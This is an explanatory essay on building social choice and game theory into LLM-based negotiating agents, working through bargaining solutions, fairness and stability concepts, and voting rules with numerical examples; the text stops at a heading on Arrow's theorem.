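# Building social choice and game theory into learning-based agents that negotiate

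## What is being proposed, and why?

A learning-based agent is a computer program that acts towards goals and whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than hand-written rules. Today it is usually a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, with tools such as a calendar, a web browser or a payment account. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it should serve. Someone might ask an agent to find a time for a meeting or negotiate the price of a used bicycle. The other side may well have an agent too, and then the two programs must reach an agreement.

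Learning-based agents mostly negotiate by talking, much as the people in their training data talked. They usually have no explicit rule for weighing one party's wishes against another's, and they don't calculate how the other party will respond to an offer. Some researchers want to add both, using social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. They hope that agents with these tools would reach agreements that are fairer and that nobody has a reason to abandon.

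### Basic terms

Preferences rank outcomes, for example Tuesday above Monday and Monday above Thursday. Utility gives each outcome a number, so it also shows how far apart the outcomes are. If Tuesday is worth 10 to someone, Monday 9 and Thursday 1, then Thursday is far worse for them than the other two.

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Two strangers who swap collectables by post are playing one, since each can send the promised item or junk. Their choices form a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this type, if the payoffs are those that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses. If both traders are honest, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 1.5 and the victim loses 0.5. If both cheat, both get 0. Cheating therefore earns half a point more whatever the other trader does, and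 two traders who reason this way both send junk. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone, even though both traders would do better with an honest swap. Other games have several equilibria. Everyone driving on the left is one and everyone driving on the right is another, and a single driver cannot work out by reasoning which it should be.

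An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several parties' preferences into one decision. One example is plurality voting, which five flatmates use when each names a takeaway and they order from the one with the most votes. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what the parties in an interaction may do and what outcome follows. One mechanism for sharing a cake between two children is to have one cut it and the other pick first. A greedy cutter then has as much reason to cut evenly as a generous one, because the other child can take the larger piece.

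### The argument of Dignum and Dignum

In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia and Frank Dignum, computer scientists at Umeå University in Sweden, argue for bringing these ideas back. Their first concern is reliability. A language model always produces some decision, but its past decisions don't guarantee what it will decide next. An agent might book conference flights that fit around the sessions, then on the next trip choose a return flight on the last morning because that ticket is on sale. Or, if the person it was asked to book an appointment with is busy, it might book someone else who is free. If other agents then act on the booking, the user may notice only many steps later and have to undo a whole chain of actions.

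Dignum and Dignum also argue that developers design and test agents one at a time, although any setting worth automating already contains other agents, human or artificial, with their own objectives. Many of the risks come from agents acting together or at cross-purposes. The Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems research community has studied these problems for more than three decades, but Dignum and Dignum argue that current agents make little use of what it learned. Their coordination emerges from large-scale training or improvised adjustment, and they rarely aggregate preferences or analyse equilibria explicitly. If they did, they could negotiate outcomes that are fairer and more stable as well as effective.

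A table in the paper compares ten of the older concepts with current practice. Dignum and Dignum mark social choice and voting as "not used", negotiation and argumentation as "absent", and mechanism design as "rarely applied". They also list trust and reputation as absent and social norms as "not modeled". They describe game theory as having "minimal use" and reasoning about other agents' beliefs as very rudimentary.

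These marks are the two researchers' own judgement, not based on a count of systems, and some look too harsh. A year earlier, *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had reviewed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together. In the most common arrangement, which the paper calls dictatorial, one agent with a title such as "leader" or "judge" has the final say. A good number of the systems did vote, but always by plurality, the crudest form of voting, or a close variant. Many of those votes were about which answer to a question is correct, not about how to reconcile principals who want different things. There is also more research on strategy than the marks indicate. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, covers work ranging from Cicero, a 2022 program that negotiates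 in the board game Diplomacy, to training methods in which copies of a model improve by playing each other.

*Agentifying Agentic AI* is a position paper without experiments, so it does not test whether adding explicit aggregation and strategic analysis to agents would make their agreements fairer and more stable. This is the larger gap in the argument, because that claim needs evidence beyond showing that agents lack these features.

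### Scheduling a meeting

Dignum and Dignum illustrate social choice with calendar agents that must agree on a time. Each agent lists the times when its principal is free, the system keeps the times that appear on every list, and the agents vote among those times.

Suppose that Asha, Ben and Carla are all free on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and that Carla likes Thursday best. Her agent lists only Thursday. Thursday is then the only day on all three lists, so it wins without a vote. This is Carla's best move if the other two agents list their free days honestly. If all three agents list only their users' favourite days, and those differ, no day is on all three lists and there is no meeting.

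The designer can respond by requiring a minimum number of options, as Dignum and Dignum suggest. With a minimum of three, Carla's agent has to put Monday and Tuesday back, unless it pads the list with hours when it expects the others to be asleep. But a person who really has only one free hour can then no longer give a truthful answer that the system accepts, and no minimum suits everybody.

The next question is whether agents may see each other's ballots when they vote. Suppose ties go to the earliest day, Asha's agent votes for Monday, Ben's votes for Tuesday, and Carla ranks Thursday first, Tuesday second and Monday last. If the ballots are hidden and Carla's agent votes for her favourite, the three days tie and she gets Monday. With open ballots, her agent can wait, see that Thursday cannot win, and vote for Tuesday, which then wins. Every agent therefore has a reason to wait, and the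 poll stalls. Hiding the ballots removes that reason, though an agent can still gain by correctly guessing how the others will vote.

This small example contains all the parts of the proposal. The vote is an aggregation rule, listing only a single slot is game-theoretic reasoning, and the minimum and the secret ballots are part of the mechanism. Dignum and Dignum add that the system works well partly because agents understand the mechanism and know how to advance their users' preferences within it. But the same understanding leads an agent to list a single slot, so the rules need to improve as agents get better at strategy.

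### Where the idea comes from

The idea that computers should bargain under carefully chosen rules dates from the early years of multi-agent research. In the 1990s Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, observed that others had used game theory to decide how to program a computer for a given interaction, whereas they wanted to design the interaction itself. They separated the protocol, which fixes what deals and offers the agents may make, from the strategy, which determines what each agent proposes. In chess, the protocol would be the rules and the strategy would be how a player chooses moves.

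Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a couple with one car and two jobs. If each spouse were alone, the best plan would be to take the car. Since they share it, they need a joint plan. Perhaps the husband drops his wife at her work and then drives to his, which takes him extra time. A protocol sets the rules for how the two may agree on who takes on such extra burdens. Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted protocols to be efficient, so that nothing is wasted, and stable, so that no designer has a reason to swap the recommended strategy for a manipulative one. They also wanted protocols to be simple, to need no central decision-maker and to treat the agents alike. They did not expect to achieve all of this at once. When agents keep the value of their goals private, a strict mechanism turned out to be more stable and a tolerant one more efficient.

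They also thought that game theory suits machines better than people, because a strategy in the theory is a full set of rules that a player adopts before play begins, and a conventional program is such a set. A language model fits much less well, since nobody wrote its strategy down and the same request can produce different behaviour on different days. Dignum and Dignum ask, in part, for a return to agents whose conduct a designer can specify and check.

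Dafoe and colleagues extended the programme to machine learning. They argued that the field had given too much attention to contests such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent research citations in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They also distinguished the "vertical" problem of getting an agent to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem, which arises when several principals' preferences count. An obedient agent such as Carla's, with its one slot, can solve the vertical problem perfectly and still leave the horizontal one unsolved.

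*Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2024) describes a game between two agents whose utilities almost match humanity's, but whose only equilibrium is terrible for the agents and everyone else. A version of the traveller's dilemma shows how this can happen. Each agent names a whole number from 1 to 100, and the public's benefit is the lower of the two. Each agent's utility is also the lower number, except that if the numbers differ, the agent who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. If both say 100, either can do better by saying 99, which yields 101. The other then does better with 98, and the undercutting continues until both say 1. The public then gets 1 instead of a possible 100, even though each agent's utility is always within 2 of the public's.

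Conitzer cites the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case of automated systems interacting badly. American share prices collapsed for no good underlying reason, and trading algorithms played a large part. He argues separately for social choice, because developers train language models on feedback from people who disagree, and somebody has to decide whose feedback counts and how to combine it.

### Three places for explicit reasoning

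Proposals that sound alike can differ in where they put the reasoning, and so in who has to adopt it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual's perspective, which concerns how one agent can do well among others, from a planner's, which concerns how a whole population can do well. A group that needs a common decision falls between the two.

Reasoning inside one agent is the easiest to introduce, because a developer can add it without anyone else's consent. The change can be as small as a prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt, Social Chain-of-Thought, that makes a model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. More ambitious designs attach a solver, a program that computes an equilibrium or some other optimum from an explicit description of the game. Either way, the agent serves its own principal better, but the other party has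 no guarantee of fairness.

A joint decision rule changes how the agents' preferences are turned into a decision, but not the agents themselves. Zhao and colleagues built one such module, GEDI, which collects a ranking from each agent and applies a voting rule to the rankings. One of its rules is the Borda count. With four options, an agent's first choice earns three points, its second two, its third one and its last none, and the option with the highest total wins. All the agents have to accept the result, and the rule uses only the rankings they choose to report.

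Rules of interaction influence what agents do while leaving each one free to pursue its own goals. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a delivery network in which agents represent trucks. When a package comes in, each agent calculates the cost of adding it to its planned route and submits a bid, and the lowest bid wins. Trucks can join or leave without any redesign, and an agent can learn for itself which districts often have packages. The operator can also change the goal from minimizing the average delivery time to limiting the longest one, or to saving fuel. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the approach to whole markets of AI agents, with auctions to allocate resources fairly and settle conflicting preferences. The approach requires someone with authority over the platform and agents that respond to incentives as the designer assumed.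 For example, a truck's agent will bid its true cost only if the payment rule makes honesty worthwhile.

These approaches overlap. A vote is itself a small mechanism, as the calendar agents found, and an agent that knows an auction's rules will reason about them.

### The rival view

Negotiating agents may not need social choice and game theory built in. Models keep getting better at reasoning, and a capable one might work out how others will respond, or write out the game and call a solver when the stakes justify it.

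Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, formalizes this view for agents that interact repeatedly. Each agent holds several hypotheses about the other's strategy and updates their probabilities as it watches the other play. It draws one hypothesis according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium with no special training, provided each agent's hypotheses include the other's true strategy from the start. The theorem excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors.

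Kang's experiments are less favourable to the rival view than the theorem is. Two copies of a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played five games for at least 200 rounds. With plain prompting and its reasoning switched off, the model ended in some equilibrium in four of the games, and it did so in all five when it first predicted the opponent's move. But an outcome in which both traders send junk also counts as an equilibrium. Both methods scored 0 per cent in every game when the test was whether the players kept to a particular cooperative pattern described in the prompt. Adding a procedure that inferred the opponent's strategy and simulated the consequences of different plans raised the score to 99.5 per cent or more. The model needed no retraining, as Kang claims, but it did need explicit strategic reasoning around it, which is the first thing the proposal's supporters want to add.

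Other evidence is mixed. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that most models can play a best response when explicitly told to, but that with looser instructions they tend to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium. The textbook finds that larger models do not reliably coordinate better, but it relies mainly on models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

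An agent that calls a solver must still supply the players, the possible moves and everyone's utilities. In a haggle over a bicycle, for example, the buyer's agent does not know the seller's lowest acceptable price. An agent that specifies the game well and then calls a solver is doing explicit game theory, and the only difference is that the agent rather than its designer decided when to use it.

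More capability would also leave some of the problem unsolved. Flawless reasoners who each pursue their own utility reach the bad equilibrium in Conitzer's game. And three calendar agents cannot deduce whether Asha's dislike of Thursday should outweigh Carla's liking for it. The rival view is therefore strongest against proposals to build strategic reasoning into a single agent, and much weaker against proposals for joint decision rules and better rules of interaction.

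## What makes an outcome fair, and what makes it stable?

Bargaining theory has several exact definitions of both "fair" and "stable". The main fairness standards lead to different divisions of the same goods, and an agreement can be stable under one definition but not another.

### The bargaining problem

The standard model of negotiation comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). It consists of a set of feasible agreements and a disagreement point. Each agreement is represented by the utilities it gives the parties, (u₁, u₂), and the disagreement point, (d₁, d₂), is what they get if they fail to agree. Party i's gain from an agreement is uᵢ − dᵢ, and the gains together make up the surplus.

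Suppose two agents must divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 4 and each unit of B at 1. Agent 2 values each unit of A at 1 and each unit of B at 2. They can split the goods as finely as they like. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Owning everything would be worth 500 to agent 1 and 300 to agent 2.

Almost everyone accepts two minimum requirements for an agreement. It should be individually rational, meaning that no party is worse off than at the disagreement point, and Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another. Halving both goods gives (250, 150), which is individually rational but not Pareto efficient. If agent 1 then swaps its 50 units of B for agent 2's 50 units of A, both gain and the result is (400, 200).

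These requirements do little to determine which outcomes are fair. If agent 2 takes everything, the outcome (0, 300) is also Pareto efficient, because any change would leave agent 2 with less. Similarly, when agents bargain over a price, any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum is efficient and individually rational, so a high deal rate is no evidence of fair prices. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language-model agents bargain with a simulated counterpart. The leading models closed nearly all the deals they could, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won.

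### Four rules for dividing the gains

The utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the largest sum, u₁ + u₂. Each unit goes to whichever agent values it more, so agent 1 gets all of A, agent 2 gets all of B, and the utilities are (400, 200).

The egalitarian rule makes the gains equal, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and as large as possible. Starting from (400, 200), agent 1 has to give agent 2 some of its A. For each unit transferred, agent 1 loses 4 points and agent 2 gains only 1. After 40 units both agents have 240, and the total has fallen from 600 to 480.

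The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂). At (400, 200) the product is 80,000. Moving one unit of A to agent 2 would reduce it to 396 × 201 = 79,596, and moving one unit of B to agent 1 would reduce it to 401 × 198 = 79,398, so the agents should keep the current allocation. Roughly, a transfer raises the product when it increases one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's.

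The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here the best possible gains are 500 and 300. If agent 1 hands over about 11.8 units of A, the gains are roughly (353, 212), about 71 per cent of each agent's maximum.

| Rule | Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good | 50 A, 50 B | 50 A, 50 B | (250, 150) | 400 |
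| Utilitarian | 100 A | 100 B | (400, 200) | 600 |
| Nash | 100 A | 100 B | (400, 200) | 600 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 88.2 A | 11.8 A, 100 B | (353, 212) | 565 |
| Egalitarian | 60 A | 40 A, 100 B | (240, 240) | 480 |

The utilitarian and Nash rules agree in this example, but they often differ. In Nash's own illustration, Bill and Jack barter without money. Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The utilitarian rule would leave the ball with Bill, because it is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4, which raises the total from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56.

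### Why multiply the gains?

Nash did not begin with the product. He wrote down properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only one rule has all of them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the modern version, which has four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: the rule never picks a wasteful agreement.
- Symmetry: if the feasible agreements and the disagreement point look the same from both sides, the parties get the same.
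- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the parties stick with it.

The A and B example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us divide agent 1's utilities by 400 and agent 2's by 200. The Nash point (400, 200) becomes (1, 1), and every other feasible agreement now has utilities that add up to 2 or less. Suppose the agents could reach any pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency force the answer (1, 1). Removing the agreements that weren't available in the original problem leaves (1, 1) in place, so by contraction independence it remains the answer. The same steps work for any two-party problem, because if a feasible point had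 a sum above 2, some feasible point would have a product greater than 1, which is the maximum.

Contraction independence is the disputed axiom. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces contraction independence with a monotonicity condition. This condition requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best possible gain stays the same. The paper shows that these four axioms lead to a different unique solution.

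The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the agents can toss a weighted coin to choose between deals, and an outsider offers to exchange all the goods for a package worth 300 to agent 1 and 290 to agent 2. Every old deal is still available, and neither agent's maximum has changed. But the Nash solution moves from (400, 200) to about (311, 280), so agent 1 loses 89 points because of the offer. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (353, 212) to about (373, 224), so both agents gain. Which solution is fairer depends on whether one thinks agent 1 had a claim to its earlier 400.

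Attitudes to risk also matter. Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the more cautious party gets a worse deal, which few people would call fair. In an example that Kıbrıs uses, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff that the candidate will charge on European goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If neither side minds risk, both solutions give a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate becomes risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff to 0.38.

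This is easier to accept if the solution is a prediction of what rational bargainers would do, as Nash intended. He described symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, warn that the strategic theory of bargaining is only peripherally relevant to what a just agreement would be. Anyone who uses the Nash solution as a fairness standard therefore has to defend its axioms as moral requirements, even if it predicts outcomes well.

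### The scale of the numbers

Suppose agent 1 reports the same preferences with every number divided by five, so that A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2. It still likes A four times as much as B, but agent 2 now has the higher number for both goods, so the utilitarian rule gives agent 2 everything. The egalitarian rule gives agent 1 more than before, all of A and about 55 units of B, because agent 1 needs more goods to reach an equal gain when its numbers are smaller. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky allocations do not change.

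Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, give a more extreme case. Two agents divide ten identical items. The first agent values each item at 1, and the second values each at a billion. The utilitarian rule gives all ten items to the second agent, the egalitarian rule gives nine to the first, and the Nash rule gives five to each.

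Which bargaining solution is right depends on what the utility numbers mean. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit the view that the size of a utility number has no meaning in itself. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions require the second view, that it measures something real, such as willingness to pay. If an agent gets its numbers by asking a language model to rate options from 1 to 10, the second view is hard to defend, because nothing ensures that one person's 7 means as much as another's.

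### Envy

The four rules use only the parties' utilities. Envy-freeness also depends on who holds what. An allocation is envy-free if every party values its own share at least as much as anyone else's.

The egalitarian allocation fails this test. Agent 1 holds 60 units of A, worth 240 to it. Agent 2 holds 40 units of A and all of B, which agent 1 would value at 160 + 100 = 260. So agent 1 envies agent 2, even though their utilities are equal. The allocation also fails a related test, proportionality, which requires that each of n parties gets at least 1/n of what the whole collection is worth to it. Half of each good would be worth 250 to agent 1, which is more than the 240 it gets.

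The Nash allocation passes both tests, and Eckart and colleagues use a market to explain why. Each agent gets one dollar, and both goods cost one cent per unit. Agent 1 buys 100 units of A, agent 2 buys 100 units of B, and nothing is left over. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's share with the same dollar. When goods are divisible and values add up, as here, the Nash allocation always matches the outcome of such an equal-budget market. For more general utilities the two can differ, and *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) notes that some agents may then envy others under the Nash allocation.

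Many real goods cannot be split. If two people both want the only office with a window, one of them will envy the other. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, which allows envy if it would disappear once one item was removed from the envied share. The Nash rule meets this standard when each party's value for a share is the sum of its values for the items in it. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of the parties' utilities, essentially only the Nash rule always meets the standard. The same is true if the standard allows up to five items to be removed, or up to fifty, even when all the goods are identical.

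This is the strongest argument for the Nash rule as a fairness standard, but Eckart and colleagues avoid the restriction by first rescaling each agent's values so that the whole collection is worth 1 to everyone. With two agents, a family of other rules then guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. They also show that for chores, no rule based on utilities alone can guarantee even approximate envy-freeness. Agents often divide chores, such as the extra driving in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example of the couple with one car, so a designer can't assume that the results for goods also hold for chores.

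### What "stable" can mean

A Nash equilibrium is different from the Nash bargaining solution. It requires only that neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone, so almost any division can be one. In a game that Nash proposed in 1953, two parties state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are jointly feasible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement utilities. Demands of 240 each are an equilibrium because neither agent can raise its demand without losing the deal. Demands of 400 and 200 are also an equilibrium, as is every other efficient and individually rational pair, as Binmore and colleagues note. Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't determine which pair the agents should choose.

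An agreement is self-enforcing if the parties want to carry it out even when nobody can compel them to. Bargaining solutions usually assume that agreements will be enforced. An honest swap between the two collectors who trade by post is fair by most standards, but each collector gains by sending junk, so the swap needs an escrow service, a court or the prospect of future business to make it stable.

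With three or more parties, groups can also defect. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by leaving and acting on its own. When the parties can divide value freely, the core contains every division of the full total in which the members of each group S together receive at least v(S), the total that S can secure by itself.

Sometimes no such division exists. Suppose three parties divide 100 by majority vote, so that any two of them can take everything. To keep each pair from leaving, the division must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 100, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 100 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 100. Adding these up gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 300, so the shares must total at least 150. Only 100 is available, so the core is empty. Any two parties can abandon an equal three-way split and take 50 each. The party they leave out can then offer one of them 60 to switch, and the bargaining can continue this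 way without end. Voting rules can produce similar cycles.

In other cases the core exists but is very lopsided. Binmore and colleagues discuss a seller with one item and two possible buyers. If both buyers value the item at 1 and the seller values it at 0, the only price in the core is 1, because at any lower price the buyer who missed out would offer slightly more. The seller therefore takes the whole surplus. The Shapley value, a standard of fairness, gives each party the average of what it adds when the group assembles in random order. The seller adds 1 unless it arrives first, so it gets 2/3. A buyer adds something only when it arrives second, right after the seller, so each buyer gets 1/6. Many people would find that division fairer, but the seller and one buyer could leave together and share 1 instead of the 5/6 they get between them.

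Stable matching applies the same idea to who works with whom. A matching is stable if no two parties would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. Suppose two translators, Ines and Omar, each need one of two publishers, Park and Quill. Ines prefers Park and Omar prefers Quill, but Park prefers Omar and Quill prefers Ines. Matching Ines with Park and Omar with Quill is stable because both translators have their first choice. The opposite matching is also stable because both publishers have theirs. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a two-sided problem of this kind always has at least one stable matching. But in this example, both stable matchings give one side its first choice and the other side its last.

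### Bargaining when delay is costly

When two parties make their demands simultaneously, almost every efficient division is stable. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a more realistic procedure can leave only one stable division. Two parties bargain over a surplus of 1. Party 1 makes an offer, party 2 accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, and they continue to alternate for as long as necessary. A share agreed one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, each round of delay reduces a share's value by a tenth.

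Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is a best response at every point the bargaining might reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a promise to refuse an offer the party would actually want to accept.

Let x be the share that the party making the offer keeps. If the other party refuses, it makes the next offer and keeps x, which is worth δx today. It will therefore accept δx now, and the proposer has no reason to give more. So 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5 the proposer keeps two thirds. With δ = 0.9 it keeps about 53 per cent, and with δ = 0.99 just over 50. The parties agree in the first round because waiting would waste value.

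No other equilibrium exists. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the least. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. A responder always accepts more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Together, these bounds imply that M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ).

The result approaches the Nash bargaining solution as δ approaches 1, and the A and B example shows why. With δ = 0.9, the agents settle on about (406, 188) if agent 1 makes the first offer and about (366, 209) if agent 2 does. In each case the responder gets 0.9 of what it would have had as proposer. The two outcomes therefore have the same product, about 76,250, because one utility is multiplied by 0.9 and the other divided by it. They lie on opposite sides of the Nash solution, (400, 200), which has the largest product. With δ = 0.99, the outcomes are about (401, 199) and (397, 201). As delay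 reduces utility less, the two outcomes move closer together, and both approach the Nash solution because it lies between them.

So a fairness standard and a stability standard can lead to the same division, but the match breaks easily. If the parties differ in patience, the more patient one gets more, and the limit becomes a version of the Nash solution that gives extra weight to that party's gain. Binmore and colleagues also describe a variant in which each round costs the parties a fixed amount instead of a percentage. If the party that makes the first offer has even a slightly lower cost, it takes the whole surplus. When three parties take turns and δ is at least 0.5, every possible division is an equilibrium.

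If two parties divide a dollar in whole cents and lose less than 1 per cent of its value per round, the result fails and any division is again an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues thought in 1989 that this would seldom matter in practice, because delay usually costs more than the smallest unit of money. That assumption is less safe for software, since two programs can exchange offers in a fraction of a second and may lose almost no value per round.

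A designer who uses the Nash solution must also choose the right disagreement point. Suppose agent 1 has an offer elsewhere worth 350. If the designer enters 350 as agent 1's disagreement utility, the Nash solution shifts to (425, 150). But Binmore and colleagues explain that in face-to-face bargaining of Rubinstein's type, an outside offer matters only if it beats what the party would get by staying. Agent 1 already expects 400, so its threat to leave for 350 is not credible, and the outcome remains (400, 200). In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) found that the Nash solution also emerges when the parties fear a breakdown of talks instead of delay, again provided that the disagreement point reflects what pushes them to settle.

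### Choosing a standard

A designer can't always make an outcome both fair and stable. An equal split among three parties under majority rule is fair by nearly every standard, yet any two of them can overturn it. In the A and B example, the egalitarian outcome of (240, 240) is stable if the agents start with nothing. If each already owns half of both goods, agent 1 can refuse and keep its utility of 250. The designer can adapt the egalitarian rule by treating (250, 150) as the disagreement point, which leads to (320, 220). Each agent then gains 70, but their final utilities are unequal, so a designer who wanted equal outcomes has to give that up to get an agreement agent 1 will accept.

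Developers already make such choices when they choose an agent's training objective. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, built a generative model that proposes how to divide utility between negotiators, and steered its proposals towards the Nash solution. Every proposal was individually rational. On their measure of closeness to the Nash optimum, the model scored 99 per cent on synthetic problems, and 54 and 89 per cent on two collections of human negotiations. But in their abstract they describe the Nash solution as maximising joint surplus, which is what the utilitarian rule does. The two rules give different results in Nash's barter example, where Bill keeps his ball under the utilitarian rule but gives it to Jack under the Nash solution.

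## How can many preferences become one decision?

The bargaining solutions all need utilities, but an agent often has less information. It may know only that its principal would rather meet on Tuesday than on Monday. Voting rules use rankings like this, and they suit decisions that the parties cannot split, such as the day of a meeting. But different rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, and two theorems show that every rule lacks some desirable property.

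### Voting rules

Suppose seven agents are choosing a day. Three rank Monday first, then Tuesday, then Thursday. Two rank Tuesday first, then Thursday, then Monday, and the other two rank Thursday first, then Tuesday, then Monday. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so Monday wins with three votes, even though the other four agents rank it last. If the agents voted on two days at a time, Tuesday would beat Monday 4 to 3 and Thursday 5 to 2.

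An option that beats every other in these head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in 18th-century France. A Condorcet method is any rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. These methods differ in how they choose when there is no Condorcet winner. Shah and Micha give two examples in slides for a university course. Copeland's rule scores each option by the number of rivals it beats. Maximin compares the options' weakest head-to-head results and picks the option whose weakest result is best.

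The Borda count also picks Tuesday here, but it does not always pick the Condorcet winner. Suppose three agents rank Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and two rank Tuesday, Thursday, Monday. A majority ranks Monday first, so it beats each of the other days head to head. But with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Monday gets 6 points and Tuesday gets 7. Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the argument about such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments for both candidates in a similar example. Tuesday looks better if the two agents who rank Monday last would hate it. But their ballots don't show how strongly they feel, and the Borda count treats every step down a ranking as an equal loss.

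### Majorities that go in circles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the three calendar agents report these rankings:

- Asha: Monday, Tuesday, Thursday
- Ben: Tuesday, Thursday, Monday
- Carla: Thursday, Monday, Tuesday

Asha and Carla prefer Monday to Tuesday, Asha and Ben prefer Tuesday to Thursday, and Ben and Carla prefer Thursday to Monday. Whichever day the group picks, two of the three would rather switch to another.

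Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result, because the day left out of the first vote always wins. If the agents first vote between Monday and Tuesday, Monday wins and then loses to Thursday. If they start with Tuesday and Thursday instead, Tuesday wins and then loses to Monday.

How often cycles occur depends on how varied the preferences are. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, they become more common as voters and options are added. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small regularities in what people want can make cycles much rarer.

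A maximal lottery handles cycles by giving each option a probability. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each name an option and may choose at random. Each player's payoff is the number of voters who prefer its option to the other player's, minus the number who prefer the other player's. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for this game. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, note that such an equilibrium always exists, and that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability if there is one. For Asha, Ben and Carla, the game works like rock-paper-scissors, so each day gets a probability of one third.

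The probabilities are unequal when the majorities differ in size. Suppose four agents have Asha's ranking, three have Ben's and two have Carla's. Monday now beats Tuesday by 3 votes, Tuesday beats Thursday by 5, and Thursday beats Monday by 1. The maximal lottery gives Monday 5/9, Thursday 3/9 and Tuesday 1/9. Against Tuesday, the lottery wins by 3 votes if it picks Monday and loses by 5 if it picks Thursday, so its average margin is 5/9 × 3 − 3/9 × 5 = 0. Its average margins against Monday and Thursday are also zero, so no single day beats the lottery on average.

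Ma and colleagues use the idea to decide which AI agent should handle a given prompt, based on people's comparisons of agents' answers. Leaderboards usually give each agent one score, which cannot represent a cycle. The method instead learns a lottery for each type of prompt and treats every agent with a positive probability as a winner. Randomness is easy to accept in a decision that recurs thousands of times, but a group making a single decision, such as choosing a wedding date, may not want to leave it to chance.

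### Arrow's theorem

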